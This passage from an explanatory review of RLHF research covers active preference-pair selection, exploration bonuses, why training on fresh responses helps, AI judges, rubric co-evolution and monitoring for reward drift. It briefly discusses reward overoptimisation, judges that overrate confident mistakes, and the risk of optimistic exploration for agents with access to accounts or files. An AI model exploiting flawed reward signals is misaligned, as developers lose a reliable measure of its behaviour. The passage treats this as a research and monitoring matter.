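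Asghari and colleagues' most efficient method works within this limit. For each prompt, it draws 16 responses from the current model, which form 120 pairs. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which response in a pair would win, and the method requests a preference label for the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

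Christiano and colleagues used the same rule in 2017. Here it worked better than choosing pairs at random, although it often hadn't with robots and games, possibly because a hundred networks measure uncertainty better than three. Every candidate pair also comes from the current policy, so none of the questions are about behaviour it has abandoned. The simulated rater applies one consistent standard, which a group of people may not.

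Other methods change what the model writes. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes a common approach, which picks the reward function that maximises

−loss on the comparisons + α × highest reward that any policy could earn

Suppose one reward function has a loss of 100 and its best policy would earn 3. Another has a loss of 101, but its best policy would earn 6 by writing in a style that nobody has judged. With earnings weighted by an α of 0.5, they score −98.5 and −98, so training adopts the second and the model tries the new style. If people dislike it, the second function's loss rises and training switches to the first. Zhan and colleagues' pessimistic method instead discourages styles that nobody has judged.

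*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bases its exploration bonus on how uncertain the difference in reward between two responses is, given all the comparisons so far. If response A's estimated reward is 1 point lower than B's, but the difference is uncertain by 2 points, A's reward could be up to 1 point higher. A's predicted chance of winning is 27% but could be as high as 73%, so A is worth trying. This optimism is less risky for a language model that only writes text for paid raters than for a robot or an agent with access to real accounts or files.

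### An explanation without new information

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a submission to ICLR 2026, offers a different account of why reinforcement learning works so well. Sampling more responses from a model and scoring them with a reward model adds no information about what people want, because all of that information came from the original comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that reinforcement learning and direct training on the comparisons have the same best solutions under idealised conditions, including a policy and a reward model that can express the same set of preferences.

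Fresh responses still did better in experiments that roughly met those conditions. After a 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO on stored responses, its summaries beat human-written ones in 49.7% of comparisons. With the same loss and number of updates, training instead on the model's fresh responses, labelled by a reward model fitted to the same human preference judgments, gave 56.1%.

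The proposed explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network needs fewer examples to learn a simple rule, so the reward model learns more from the comparisons than direct training does. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that satisfies the rule. One result supports this explanation: making the reward model much smaller than the policy barely changed how well the reward model picked the best of up to 25 summaries.

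The paper then reports results on two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, the advantage of fresh responses shrank to about 1 percentage point. In the other task, the score depended on matching the words of a hidden reference summary, so a good judge would have to know the answer already. Fresh responses gave no improvement there, scoring 0.352 compared with 0.354 for stored ones. Both results were predicted, so they support the explanation more strongly than if it had been fitted to them afterwards, although both tasks also differ from ordinary summarising in other ways.

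Reward models also coped better with unfamiliar responses than one might expect. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) tested them on responses from models whose outputs weren't in the human comparisons. They chose better responses than policies trained on the same comparisons and used as judges, although neither generalises very well. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a more encouraging result with an AI judge, which scored 25,600 answers from a small language model over 100 training steps. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, so training didn't inflate it. The questions had definite answers and the training was short, which makes this an easier test than open-ended writing.

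The explanations make different predictions. If stale comparisons are the main problem, new human comparisons should help most after the policy has moved far from the labelled responses, and more scoring by the old reward model won't replace them. If ease of judging matters most, fresh responses should help even when an old reward model scores them, and should help more on long tasks, such as those AI agents do. If Sun and colleagues are right, a weak model will need stored responses first.

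All three findings can be true at once. Tang and colleagues and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* kept the human judgments fixed, so their results can't show that new judgments are unnecessary. A new response judged by a person adds information. Asghari and colleagues' results suggest that it adds a lot, but the methods they tested differed in more than the age of the comparisons.

### Present practice

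Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons in rounds in 2022, and Asghari and colleagues credit that work with showing that periodic updates improve performance. In the November 2026 talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert presents modern training after the initial text-prediction stage as many rounds of the same cycle. The model writes new responses, a reward model or an AI judge scores them, and the developer trains on the scores by DPO, PPO or rejection sampling, which keeps only the best responses for further training. Lambert also says that the open literature has large gaps, and it is hard to establish how often the leading companies still ask people for new comparisons.

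AI judges make fresh labels cheap enough to collect at every step, which removes the main reason for relying on old ones. But a judge that never changes is itself a fixed reward, so the underlying problem remains. If it rates confident mistakes too highly, collecting more labels from it won't correct the error. People still need to check the judge's labels on what the current policy writes.

Some training methods now also update the judge's instructions. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) has an AI judge score responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. When the policy's responses all start to receive similar scores, the method pauses the policy's training and improves the rubric until further changes stop helping. This keeps the scores informative, but the rubric may still separate responses by the wrong qualities.

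*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for drift in the score distribution, disagreement between judges, and responses with unusually high reward but little independent support. It also advises developers to record every version of the rubric, prompts and thresholds, since all are part of the reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* checks training done in rounds by comparing the full distribution of rewards from each round's reward model with that from a trusted reward model on 2,000 unseen instructions.
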